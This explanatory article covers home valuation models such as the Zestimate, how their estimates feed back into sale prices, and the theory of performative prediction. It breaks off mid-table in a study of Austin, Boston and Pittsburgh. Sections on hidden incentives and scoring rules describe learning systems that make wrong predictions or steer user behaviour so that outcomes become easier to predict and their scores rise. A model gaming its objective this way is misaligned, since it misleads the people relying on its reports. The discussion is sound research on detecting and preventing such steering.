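# Home valuation models that move the prices they predict

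## How home valuation models work and where their estimates are used

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data, without an appraiser's judgement of that property. Lenders, tax offices and investors use AVMs, and property websites show estimates to anyone who types in an address. The best known is the Zestimate, from the American property website Zillow. Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* dates its launch to February 2006, when it covered 40 million homes and was updated monthly. According to the company's current explainer, *What is a Zestimate?*, it now covers more than 110 million homes and is updated several times a week.

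An estimate of a home's value can affect the home's price, because buyers and sellers may see the estimate before they agree on a price. An owner who sees an estimate of $430,000 may ask for more than she had planned, and a buyer may offer more. The sale price then becomes part of the data used for later estimates. Zillow maintains that the Zestimate is "intended to track the market, not drive it". Whether valuation models do drive prices, by how much, and what happens to their errors if they do depend a good deal on how the models work and who uses them.

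### From comparable sales to an estimate

The usual method of valuing a home is older than the software. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) describes how appraisers use it. The appraiser records the property's attributes, finds recent sales of similar homes nearby (comparable sales, or "comps"), adjusts each sale price for the differences between that home and the one being valued, and reconciles the adjusted prices into one value.

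A hypothetical house has 1,800 square feet, two bathrooms and no garage. It is in a town where prices are rising by 0.5% a month and buyers pay about $150 for an extra square foot, $15,000 for a second bathroom and $12,000 for a garage.

| Comparable sale | Sale price | Change for time | Change for features | Adjusted price | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 1,700 sq ft, two bathrooms, four months ago | $400,000 | +$8,000 | +$15,000 (size) | $423,000 | 25% |
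| B: 1,900 sq ft, two bathrooms, garage, two months ago | $450,000 | +$4,500 | −$15,000 (size), −$12,000 (garage) | $427,500 | 25% |
| C: 1,800 sq ft, one bathroom, this month | $420,000 | none | +$15,000 (bathroom) | $435,000 | 50% |

The adjustments estimate what each comp would have sold for if it had the same features as the subject home. Home B has a garage and the subject doesn't, so the garage's value is subtracted from B's price. Home C gets the most weight because it is the same size as the subject and sold most recently. The estimated value is the sum of wᵢ × (Pᵢ + aᵢ), where Pᵢ is a comp's sale price, aᵢ its total adjustment and wᵢ its weight, and the weights add up to one. The result is $430,125, or about $430,000. Equal weights would have given $428,500, so the estimate depends on the choice of weights even when the comps and adjustments are fixed.

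An appraiser makes those choices by hand, while an AVM derives them from a very large number of past sales. Until 2021, Zillow did this in stages similar to those in the table. Its software estimated how prices had moved in each county or similar region, adjusted old sales to current prices, fitted several models to predict the adjusted prices from home features, and combined the results. For homes not on the market, Zillow replaced this process in June 2021 with a single neural network covering the whole country. A neural network is a model with many internal numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are close to known answers, in this case sale prices.

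Zillow lays grids of several sizes over the map and tells the network which cell each home occupies in each grid, so the network can pick up price differences between neighbourhoods as well as between states. The model represents time as a long-run trend plus a repeating seasonal cycle. The network has no explicit list of comparable sales, but they still strongly influence its estimates indirectly, because what it learns about a small cell comes largely from the sale prices of homes there. The network also produces a low and a high value around the most likely one, and Zillow withholds the estimate when that range is too wide.

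Zillow lets owners, who have an interest in the result, correct the facts about their homes that go into its estimates. It also uses tax assessments, which are estimates of value too. It leaves out sales of foreclosed homes because they usually sell at a steep discount. Nobody visits the house, so the estimate doesn't account for a remodelled kitchen that isn't in the public record or on the owner's Zillow page.

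### What a median error measures

If the invented house sells for $445,000, the $430,000 estimate was $15,000 too low, an error of 3.4% of the sale price. The median error is the middle value when the errors for all the homes that sold are ranked by size, ignoring whether each estimate was high or low. Zillow's *The Zestimate Home Value Explained* (2015) suggests this calculation to estate agents. Half of the estimates have smaller errors than the median and half have larger ones, but the median does not show how much larger. Five homes with errors of 1%, 2%, 3.4%, 9% and 30% have a median error of 3.4%, and it would still be 3.4% if the last error were 60%.

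Zillow publishes separate median errors for on-market estimates, made while a home is for sale, and off-market estimates. In March 2022 they were 1.9% and 6.9%, and they have changed little since. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026) quotes 1.78% and 7.20% from Zillow's data refresh of August 8, 2026, or about $7,700 and $31,000 on a $430,000 house. May 2026 figures in *What's the Most Accurate Home Value Website?* (Tacher) show that the spread of errors around the median differs even more between the two types.

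| Zestimate, United States, May 2026 | On-market | Off-market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error | 1.74% | 7.20% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 85.01% | 37.73% |
| Within 10% | 95.92% | 61.81% |
| Within 20% | 99.02% | 82.61% |

More than one in six off-market estimates missed by over 20%. Accuracy also varies by place. Tacher gives a median error of 11.21% for off-market estimates in the Pittsburgh area, where the housing stock evidently suits the model less well than elsewhere. All of these figures cover only homes that sold. The great majority did not sell, so their estimates can't be checked against a sale price.

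### Why on-market estimates score so much better

Once a home goes on the market, the model has the seller's asking price as an input. The asking price is an excellent predictor of the sale price because a seller will normally accept an offer that matches it. Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context* compared asking prices and Zestimates with sale prices for 1.95 million sales from 2016. The initial asking price missed the sale price by a median of 4.2%, while the Zestimate on the day of listing missed by 7.7%. Just before the sale, after any price cuts, the asking price was off by 2.7% and the Zestimate by 3.6%. A model that only copied the latest asking price would therefore have been more accurate than the Zestimate of the time.

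A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the asking price. In 2017, the property website Redfin based its estimates for listed homes directly on the asking price, while Zillow used the price only to help choose among several estimates it had computed without it. Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* compared the two companies on homes in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Redfin was less accurate on 359 homes before listing, with a median error of 9.1% against Zillow's 7.8%, but more accurate on 404 homes after listing, with an error of 2.7% against Zillow's 4.1%. The sample is small and Zillow was writing about a competitor, though the result after listing, which matters most here, favoured Redfin.

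Zillow argued at the time that this accuracy had a drawback, because buyers consult an estimate for a second opinion on the asking price, and an estimate derived from that price can't provide one. Its example was a house in Irmo, South Carolina, mistakenly listed at $129,900,000 instead of $129,900. Redfin estimated its value at more than $130 million, while Zillow estimated about $120,000. The house sold for $130,000.

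Two years later Zillow changed course and announced that the Zestimate would now use the asking price and the number of days on the market, and that its on-market error had dropped below 2% (Zillow, 2019). The same update added the analysis of photographs, so the drop cannot be credited to the asking price alone. Other factors also lower the on-market error. A listing updates the home's recorded facts, which Zillow named in 2017 as the main reason its estimates improved after listing. Zillow also scores the last estimate shown before the home goes under contract, by which time a seller who asked too much may have cut the price. Still, the change in error over time suggests that the asking price helped. Between 2016 and 2026 the error just before sale roughly halved, from 3.6% to 1.78%, while the error without a listing went from 7.7% to 7.20%. The two pairs of figures may not have been calculated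 in exactly the same way, but a decade of better modelling seems to have done little for homes with no asking price.

Zillow says the Zestimate "does not simply mirror the list price", which is surely right for most homes, but the estimate is no longer an independent check on that price. If the seller looked at the Zestimate when setting the list price, that price feeds the earlier estimate back into the model within days, before the home has sold.

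### Appraisers and the contract price

Human valuers' appraisals influenced the prices they estimated long before websites published estimates. After a buyer who needs a mortgage agrees a price with the seller (the contract price), the lender orders an appraisal to check that the home is adequate security for the loan. An appraisal below the contract price can force the buyer to find a larger down payment, renegotiate or walk away. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, found that a low appraisal more than doubles the likelihood that the lender will refuse the loan.

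Appraisals rarely come in below the purchase price. Eriksen and colleagues examined 17 million home-purchase loans from 1992 to 2015 guaranteed by Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company where three of the four authors worked. The appraisal was above the purchase price in 64.5% of cases, exactly equal to it in 32.3%, and below it in fewer than 4%. Estimates made independently of the price would fall below it about as often as above it, and would hardly ever match it to the dollar.

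One test of whether the negotiated prices were simply right used 8,533 foreclosed homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, with no alterations in between. One appraiser valued the home before there was a buyer, and the other did so after seeing the contract. The informed appraisals were 4.2% higher on average, after allowing for local price changes. Real Estate Decoded's *Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High* reports that 45% of the uninformed appraisals reached the contract price, compared with 93% of the informed ones. Appraisers who knew the price chose more expensive comps, adjusted them upwards more generously and gave more weight to the most expensive ones. In the worked example, these choices would change every column the appraiser controls. Foreclosed homes are an unusual group, but the informed appraisals in 3.75 million other purchases followed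 the same pattern.

Low appraisals have since become more common. The share of appraisals below the contract price rose from 8.4% in 2013 to 15.2% in 2021, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022). These figures are not directly comparable with the "fewer than 4%" above, which is based on the final purchase price. Buyers often negotiate the price down to a low appraisal before the sale closes, so the final price no longer shows the shortfall.

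### Who publishes and consults estimates in 2026

Redfin remains Zillow's closest rival and gives its on-market median error as 1.96%. Real Estate Witch's *Redfin vs. Zillow Estimate* (June 2025) put Redfin's off-market error at 7.38% and noted that, of the websites it tested, only Redfin and Zillow tell users their median error. Realtor.com and the agency chain Re/Max also have estimators. Liezel Once's *Kelley Blue Book enters home valuation and seller lead market* (July 2026) reported that the banks JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America do too.

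Kelley Blue Book, which published its first guide to car prices in 1926, now also values homes in ten states. Owners send in details and photographs of their home's condition and get a price range within 24 hours. The company aims to be within 3% of the final sale price. It earns its revenue from estate agents, who pay a monthly fee for the names of owners who might sell. Zillow also earns money from referrals, taking up to 40% of an agent's commission. Both companies use free estimates to reach sellers early. *Kelley Blue Book launches home valuation platform* (Han, 2026) reports that 17% of the homes the company priced in its test markets were up for sale within 90 days. The valuations may not have prompted those sales, since people who are already thinking of moving are the most likely to ask for one.

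Sellers have also begun to ask chatbots what their homes are worth. In *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role*, Han (2026) cited a survey in which 82% of respondents used AI for real estate information. That could mean information of any kind, but brokers told Han that clients' questions included pricing. In The Star's *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot* (2026), the journalist Stuart A. Thompson described asking hundreds of questions over three weeks while getting his family's house ready for sale. A chatbot's figure may be based partly on published estimates found online. If those include the Zestimate, a seller can't use the chatbot's figure as a fully independent check on it.

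Agents now have to respond to automated home valuations. *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (Kearns, 2026) describes sellers who arrive with a Zestimate or a value from ChatGPT or Claude, and agents who respond with comparable sales. The article also cites an interview study with 15 real estate professionals, which found that automated values add friction to transactions and change how agents work. The interviews are good evidence that some people pay attention to these values, but they cannot show how far the values move prices.

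### Four routes from estimate to price

Estimates can affect prices most simply through the people who read them. Zillow says that its estimate does not influence a home's list price, but on the same page it describes consumers as "often forming their first impression of a home through its listing and Zestimate". Owners watch the estimate even when they have no plans to sell, and a Zillow economist told Fortune (2025) that they "may feel rattled" when it drops. Economists measure this influence as pass-through, the change in a home's price for each dollar of change in its estimate. With a pass-through of 0.15, an estimate that is $10,000 higher raises the sale price by $1,500.

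Companies called iBuyers also rely largely on AVMs to price fast cash offers for homes, which they then resell. If the owner accepts, the model's estimate more or less becomes the sale price, even if it does not change anyone's view of what the home is worth. iBuyers now buy only a small share of the several million American homes sold each year. Liezel Once reported that Opendoor, a leading iBuyer, bought 8,241 homes in 2025, down from nearly 37,000 in 2021. Zillow closed its own buying programme in 2021.

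Lenders and tax offices also base decisions on estimated home values. Most lenders will not accept a Zestimate for a loan decision, but some use AVMs built for that purpose, under rules written by regulators in the United States and Europe. The value a lender accepts limits how much it will lend, and so how much many buyers can pay. Tax offices value whole districts by formula, and the resulting tax bill is part of the cost of owning a home. The Zestimate uses these tax assessments as an input, so an error in a county's records can carry over into it.

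The remaining route is retraining. Zillow fits its model to recorded sales, including some in which the buyer or seller had consulted the model's estimate. Suppose the estimate for the invented house was $10,000 too high and, at a pass-through of 0.15, raised the sale price by $1,500. If that sale is then used as a comp and has half the weight in a neighbour's valuation, as home C had in the table, that valuation comes out $750 higher. The sales record doesn't show that the estimate raised the price, so the retrained model treats the full price as evidence of what buyers will pay.

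## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never make economic forecasts reliable, because people act on a forecast that has enough authority, and their actions change the outcome and make the forecast wrong. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that begins with Morgenstern, gives road traffic as a modern example. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

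In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast can still come true even though publishing it changes the outcome. Let R(x) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes x, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. At x = 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at x = 1 it can't be higher. So if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the two must be equal for at least one value of x. This value is called a fixed point.

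Without continuity there may be no fixed point. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. Then every forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who always copies the last outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. In the example, announcing numbers just above and just below ½ equally often produces outcomes that average ½. Perdomo also showed that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from data.

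However, a forecast that is right on average may be of little use. If an event's probability always becomes whatever the forecaster announces, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event then happens half the time, but it is no better than a coin toss at predicting each outcome. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have been exactly right every time.

### Stable models and optimal models

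*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning and gave the field its name. In the paper, the distribution of data depends on the model a company deploys, whereas standard theory assumes the distribution is fixed. The model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, D(θ) is the distribution of data after people have reacted to the model, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a data point z. For a valuation model, z is a home's features and sale price.

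The performative risk, PR(θ), is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, or the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ). The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that has the lowest average loss when all models are tested on the data from its deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber. No other model has a lower loss on those data, even if a different model would have done better after its own deployment. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable point is not in general a performative optimum, nor is an optimum in general stable.

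Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining: they deploy a model, collect new data, fit the model again and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
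- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. For instance, a loss that is linear in θ has no curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues give a case with such a loss in which retraining jumps between the two ends of the allowed range forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

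### How quickly a valuation error fades

Housing gives a simple version of all this. Suppose that

sale price = (1 − a) × true value + a × estimate,

where a is the pass-through and the true value is what the home would have sold for if nobody had seen an estimate. Take a group of identical homes worth $400,000 each, which the model values at $480,000, or 20% too much. At a = 0.15 they sell for an average of $412,000. If retraining sets the new estimate to that average, the error is now 3%. The next group sells for $401,800, which leaves an error of 0.45%.

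For squared-error loss, γ and β both equal 2 and ε equals a, so the convergence condition becomes a < 1. Each round of retraining then multiplies the error by exactly a.

| Pass-through (a) | Initial error | After one retraining | After two | After three | Retrainings to get below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 20% | 3% | 0.45% | 0.07% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5 |
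| 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 16.2% | 14.6% | 29 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | never |

When a = 1, buyers and sellers adopt the estimate, so every price is a stable point. The homes sell for $480,000, the model's measured error is zero, and more sales data would not show that they were worth $400,000. When a is above 1, prices overreact to the estimate and errors grow.

The fast recovery at low values of a applies to a one-off error. If a new error of size b is added every round, the total error settles at b/(1 − a). In a rising market, for example, where true values go up by 1% between retrainings, an estimate based on the last round's sales is always behind, by about 1.2% at a = 0.15 and about 10% at a = 0.9. If half the homes have an unrecorded remodelled kitchen, retraining may make the average estimate right while each home's estimate stays wrong.

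Retraining will remove most of a model's average error even if its estimates influenced every sale in the training data, as long as buyers and sellers get most of their information from other sources.

### How a worse estimate can get a better score

Retraining leads to the stable point, which isn't always the model with the best score. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin that comes in two types. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ for one type and ½ − θ for the other. The actual probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the best score has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

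With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model predicts 72.2% heads for the first type, which matches the outcome. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. Although this prediction is off by 2.5 percentage points, the optimal model's average squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

A model can score well by fitting the current data better or by moving the data to where prediction is easier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points and optima lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the model has little influence. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can also be far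 from optimal, and they developed methods for minimising the performative risk directly. Minimising it makes sense if it measures everything one cares about.

In housing it might not. Let d be the percentage by which the estimate is below the true value. The sale price falls by a × d percent, so the estimate misses the average sale price by only (1 − a)d, which understates its real error. Now suppose that prices of identical homes vary around their average with a variance of s² when the estimate is right, and that this variance falls by c for each percentage point of underestimation, because underpriced homes sell in a tighter range. The average squared error is

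(1 − a)²d² + s² − cd.

The average squared error is lowest at d = c / (2(1 − a)²). If a = 0.5 and c = 1, the best-scoring model underestimates every home by 2%. With s² = 4, its average squared error is 3, compared with 4 for a model whose estimates are right on average. For a $400,000 home, the best-scoring model displays $392,000 and the owner gets $396,000. The company could truthfully advertise this model as more accurate, even though the average seller would receive $4,000 less.

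The tighter range is an assumption for this example. If overpriced homes sold in a tighter range instead, the best-scoring model would overestimate. In both cases, choosing models by their accuracy after deployment favors whichever error makes prices easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining doesn't find this solution. It fits the new estimate to sales that have already happened, and the new estimate can't change how widely those prices were spread. The underestimate therefore shrinks from d to a × d each round and ends at zero. To reach d = 2, a company would have to compare models by their scores after deployment.

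### Experiments on hidden incentives

A company could make that comparison without intending to steer anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests of which training methods lead to steering. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. Learners trained with plain gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its current error, almost never did this.

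The results changed when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and then varies the copies' settings. Learners trained this way often made the wrong prediction that lowered their error later. Large populations and frequent replacement made this more likely. The loss function was the same and each learner was still minimising only its current error, so the change in behaviour came from the selection between learners.

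Another test suggests that steering can appear without that selection. A learner repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered its score in the next by a full point. The researchers set it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected every time. A learner using a simple method called Q-learning still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that seldom changes its move cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are high, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

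Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news website where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and where users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than plain training, and changed the audience faster and further. At equal accuracy it still caused more change, but only once accuracy was above 60%. Because the researchers built the feedback into the simulation, the results don't measure how strong such effects are on real websites, but they do show that the choice of training method can increase them.

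The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each one's influence benefits its successor. It mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the news website. In housing, a company would be using the risky kind of selection if it tried several versions of its estimate in different cities and kept the most accurate. Context swapping would mean rotating the versions among the cities, which would be unwise to rely on given the news results.

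### Scoring forecasts that affect outcomes

Another approach is to change the scoring rule. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. Squared error has this property, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward manipulation when the forecast does affect the outcome, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this for questions with two possible outcomes.

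*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast would come true but a different forecast gets a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that would come true. This happens because proper rules give higher scores, on average, when the outcome is more certain.

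The errors weren't negligible in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues. Across 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities. For two outcomes, they could design a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small, but accuracy then counts exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes, which is a problem for predicting house prices because they have many possible values.

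Two later papers avoid the impossibility by changing the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) subtracts an estimate of the outcome's variance from the loss. In the housing example, this removes s² − cd and leaves (1 − a)²d², which is lowest when d = 0. Estimating the variance requires sales of at least two near-identical homes with the same valuation. The score would then be the squared gap between their average price and that valuation, minus the sample variance of the prices divided by the number of sales. This seems workable for flats in a large building and much harder for unusual houses.

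In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) scores each of two or more competing forecasters on how much better it did than the others. Making the outcome more predictable helps all of them equally, so none of them gains by it. Hudson proved this for forecasters who advise someone choosing between actions, assuming they all know the true probabilities. If two valuation models were scored this way on the same sales, the spread of prices would likewise affect both scores equally and cancel out.

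Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that retraining avoids the problem, because it treats outcomes as fixed while choosing the forecast. It then ends at a fixed point, and where there are several, the starting point determines which one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a stricter separation for advanced AI systems, in which the consequences of deploying a model never affect its training or the choice of its successor. This would rule out both the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied and retraining a valuation model on sales that its own estimates had influenced. Without recent sales to learn from, a valuation model soon becomes useless when prices are changing.

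In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that when any of several forecasts would come true if issued, a system that picks one is making a decision nobody asked it to make. He proposes that the system report a set of values, determined by a rule chosen in advance. In simple cases, the set is the interval from the outcome with no forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly updating. For housing at a = 1, the rule would select the true value from the infinitely many stable prices, but applying it would require knowing what homes sell for when no estimate is displayed.

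### Can errors push prices up forever?

Sellers may respond differently to overestimates and underestimates, so the two may not have the equal and opposite effects assumed so far. An owner who sees an overestimate has good reason to ask for that much, while one who sees an underestimate can cite improvements such as a new roof to justify asking for more. In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue that errors in both directions therefore raise prices repeatedly.

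In this model, the estimate is the sum of a location value and a building value. Sales can change the location value, but the building value stays fixed. A home sells for the estimate or the owner's own figure, whichever is higher. For example, two neighbouring houses might each have a location value of $150,000 and a building value of $250,000.

If the software values the first building at $240,000, the estimate is $390,000. Buyers who visit can tell that the house is worth more, and it sells for $400,000. The software attributes the extra $10,000 to the location and raises the estimates of the homes nearby. If the software instead values the building at $260,000, the house sells for the estimate of $410,000. The neighbour, whose own estimate was correct, concludes that the market has gone up by $10,000 and asks for that much more. When the neighbour's house sells above its estimate, the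 software raises the location value. Either error can repeat whenever the homes sell.

Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million homes, each selling roughly every 2,000 days, with valuation errors ranging from $5,000 to $50,000. Inflation increased in proportion to the size of the errors. Publishing estimates only for owners who opted in could reduce this inflation by at most half, because underestimates still raised the location values.

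The asymmetry alone raises prices but does not keep them rising. Suppose that every home has a true value of $400,000 that doesn't depend on the estimates, and that the software overestimates half of them by $10,000 and underestimates the rest by $10,000. Owners adopt the overestimates and correct the underestimates, so the average sale price is $405,000. Retraining raises all the estimates by $5,000, which brings the average sale price to $407,500, and the next retraining brings it to $408,750. The increases shrink as the lower estimates approach $400,000 and need less correction. The average sale price levels off at $410,000, so buyers continue to pay 2.5% too much on average.

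Prices in the Silaghi model keep rising because owners include the published location value in their own figures. Each increase in the estimates raises what owners believe their homes are worth by the same amount, so the pass-through for location is 1. If people instead take only a share a of the location value from the estimates, and the rest from sources such as rents and incomes, the total increase from a push of $10,000 per round levels off at $10,000/(1 − a). That is about $11,800 at a = 0.15 and $100,000 at a = 0.9. The continued rise also depends on the assumption that the software never corrects a building value. Zillow's network is trained on full sale prices, so it can correct a persistent error about any feature that appears in its data.

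Silaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out limits on what buyers can afford, which could slow or temporarily freeze the rise in prices. They expect prices to settle at a different level than without the feedback, which is much more plausible than permanent inflation. They also assume a lasting seller's market in which no home sells for less than its estimate. That assumption can't hold in general, because American house prices fell for several years after 2006, the year Zillow launched the Zestimate. The paper was partly a response to 12 years of rising prices that coincided with Zillow's prominence, but many other things could explain that increase. Its model predicts that prices rise faster where estimates are less accurate. Sales data could test this, but Silaghi and colleagues checked it only in their own simulations.

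## The Zestimate in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh

How quickly a valuation error fades depends on the pass-through, and measuring the pass-through requires knowing which estimates people actually saw. Zillow's chart of past Zestimates doesn't show them, because the company fills in the chart by running old data through its current algorithm. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) built their own record for *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation*. They copied the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, recording each home's Zestimate and, if it was for sale, its asking price and what became of the listing.

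Few of these homes went on the market. The three economists had 38,491 listings (19,042 in Austin, 13,146 in Pittsburgh and 6,303 in Boston) after dropping extreme prices, homes with no Zestimate just before listing, and neighbourhoods with only one listing. They lacked most sale prices for Austin because Texas does not require anyone to disclose them. They also left out the suburbs, and two years in three cities may not represent the whole country.

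### Three algorithm updates as an experiment

Asking prices and Zestimates would be correlated even if sellers never saw a Zestimate, because both depend on what a home is worth. Fu and colleagues controlled for many recorded features, from floor area to roof type, as well as the neighbourhood and the state of each city's market in each two-week round. But sellers know more about their homes than these features capture. If Zillow has some of the same extra information, the remaining correlation overstates how much sellers rely on the Zestimate. The correlation can also understate that reliance, because owners of homes with poor recorded features may renovate before selling, which leaves those homes with low Zestimates and high asking prices.

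A better test needs a change in Zestimates that has nothing to do with the homes. Zillow's algorithm updates in April, June and October 2019 produced three such changes. Zillow announced the June update, and Fu and colleagues detected the other two from the Zestimate history chart, which normally stays the same from one snapshot to the next but changed for most homes.

Suppose the October update raises the Zestimates of homes with a third bathroom by 4% relative to other homes in the same city, and owners who list these homes just after the update ask 2% more than those who listed just before it, again relative to other homes. Only Zillow's weighting of bathrooms has changed, so the Zestimate probably caused the rise in asking prices. Each 1% increase in the Zestimate would then raise asking prices by 2/4, or 0.5%.

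Fu and colleagues made this comparison for all the recorded features and all three updates at once, using two equations:

log(Zestimate) = λ₀X + λ₁X·Post₁ + λ₂X·Post₂ + λ₃X·Post₃ + local effects + error

log(asking price) = β × log(predicted Zestimate) + ΘX + local effects + error

X stands for the home's features. Post₁ is 0 before the April update and 1 after it, and Post₂ and Post₃ work the same way for June and October. The local effects cover the neighbourhood and the city's market in that round. The first equation produces the predicted Zestimate used in the second. Because both equations include X, β is estimated only from the changes in Zillow's weights, not from a feature's ordinary effect on price. Economists call an outside source of variation like these changes an instrument.

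The method assumes that buyers and sellers don't change how they value features in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm does. That would be false if Zillow had updated its algorithm in response to a sudden shift in tastes, because asking prices and Zestimates would rise together without either causing the other. Seasonal tastes could also violate the assumption, since buyers may pay more for a patio in June than in October, and the local effects only remove seasonal changes that apply to every home in the city.

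The June update, described in Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*, is the least like an experiment because it brought asking prices and photographs into the Zestimate. For homes already on the market, Zillow was adding information the seller had just supplied, as well as changing the weights on information it already had.

### Sellers respond much more than buyers

| Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate | All 2019 listings used | Listings within about a month of an update |
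| --- | --- | --- |
| On the asking price (Zestimate before listing) | 0.733% (17,364 homes) | 0.579% (10,492 homes) |
| On the sale price, at the same asking price (Zestimate after listing) | 0.081% (1,059 homes) | 0.097% (556 homes) |

The assumption is most believable close to the updates, where tastes have little time to change. Gradual changes in tastes may have inflated the wider estimate, which would explain the lower figure of 0.579%, though some of the difference could be chance. Leaving out the June update barely changed either figure, and results were similar for houses and condominiums.

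An owner whose $430,000 Zestimate is $10,000 too high would ask for about $7,300 more by the wider estimate and $5,800 more by the narrower one. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Zillow's statement that the Zestimate does not influence list prices. They exclude any effect on the decision to sell, which Fu and colleagues took as given.

The effect on buyers is much less certain. By the time buyers look at a home, its page shows both the asking price and an updated Zestimate. Among homes with the same asking price, a Zestimate that was $10,000 too high added about $810 to the sale price, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about $1,600. Fu and colleagues used only snapshots from within three days of listing and before the seller had accepted an offer, to be sure that buyers could have seen the Zestimate. This left a small sample from Boston and Pittsburgh.

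The result also depends on the June update. Without it, the estimate fell to 0.054, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Fu and colleagues accepted snapshots from up to five days after listing, the estimate rose to 0.181, perhaps because those later Zestimates already reflected buyers' interest in the home. They found no clear effect on whether a home sold, and a clear effect on how quickly it sold only in the five-day sample.

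*Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used a different instrument, the average Zestimate of comparable homes from other neighbourhoods that Zillow had shown on the seller's page no more than twice in six snapshots. Those homes affect the seller's Zestimate, but the seller and her agent probably never looked at them. The estimated effect was 0.66 on the asking price, close to the later figure, but 0.26 on the sale price, three times the later one. The seller effect is fairly convincing because two such different methods give similar estimates of it.

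The earlier version also estimated the seller effect separately for each city: 0.878 in Austin, 0.639 in Boston and 0.545 in Pittsburgh. Austin's sellers have the least price information besides the Zestimate, since they can't easily look up what their neighbours' homes sold for.

### How the Zestimate follows the price

Zestimates moved sharply towards asking prices once homes were listed.

| City | Average Zestimate before listing | Average Zestimate after listing | Average asking price |
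| --- | --- | --- | --- |
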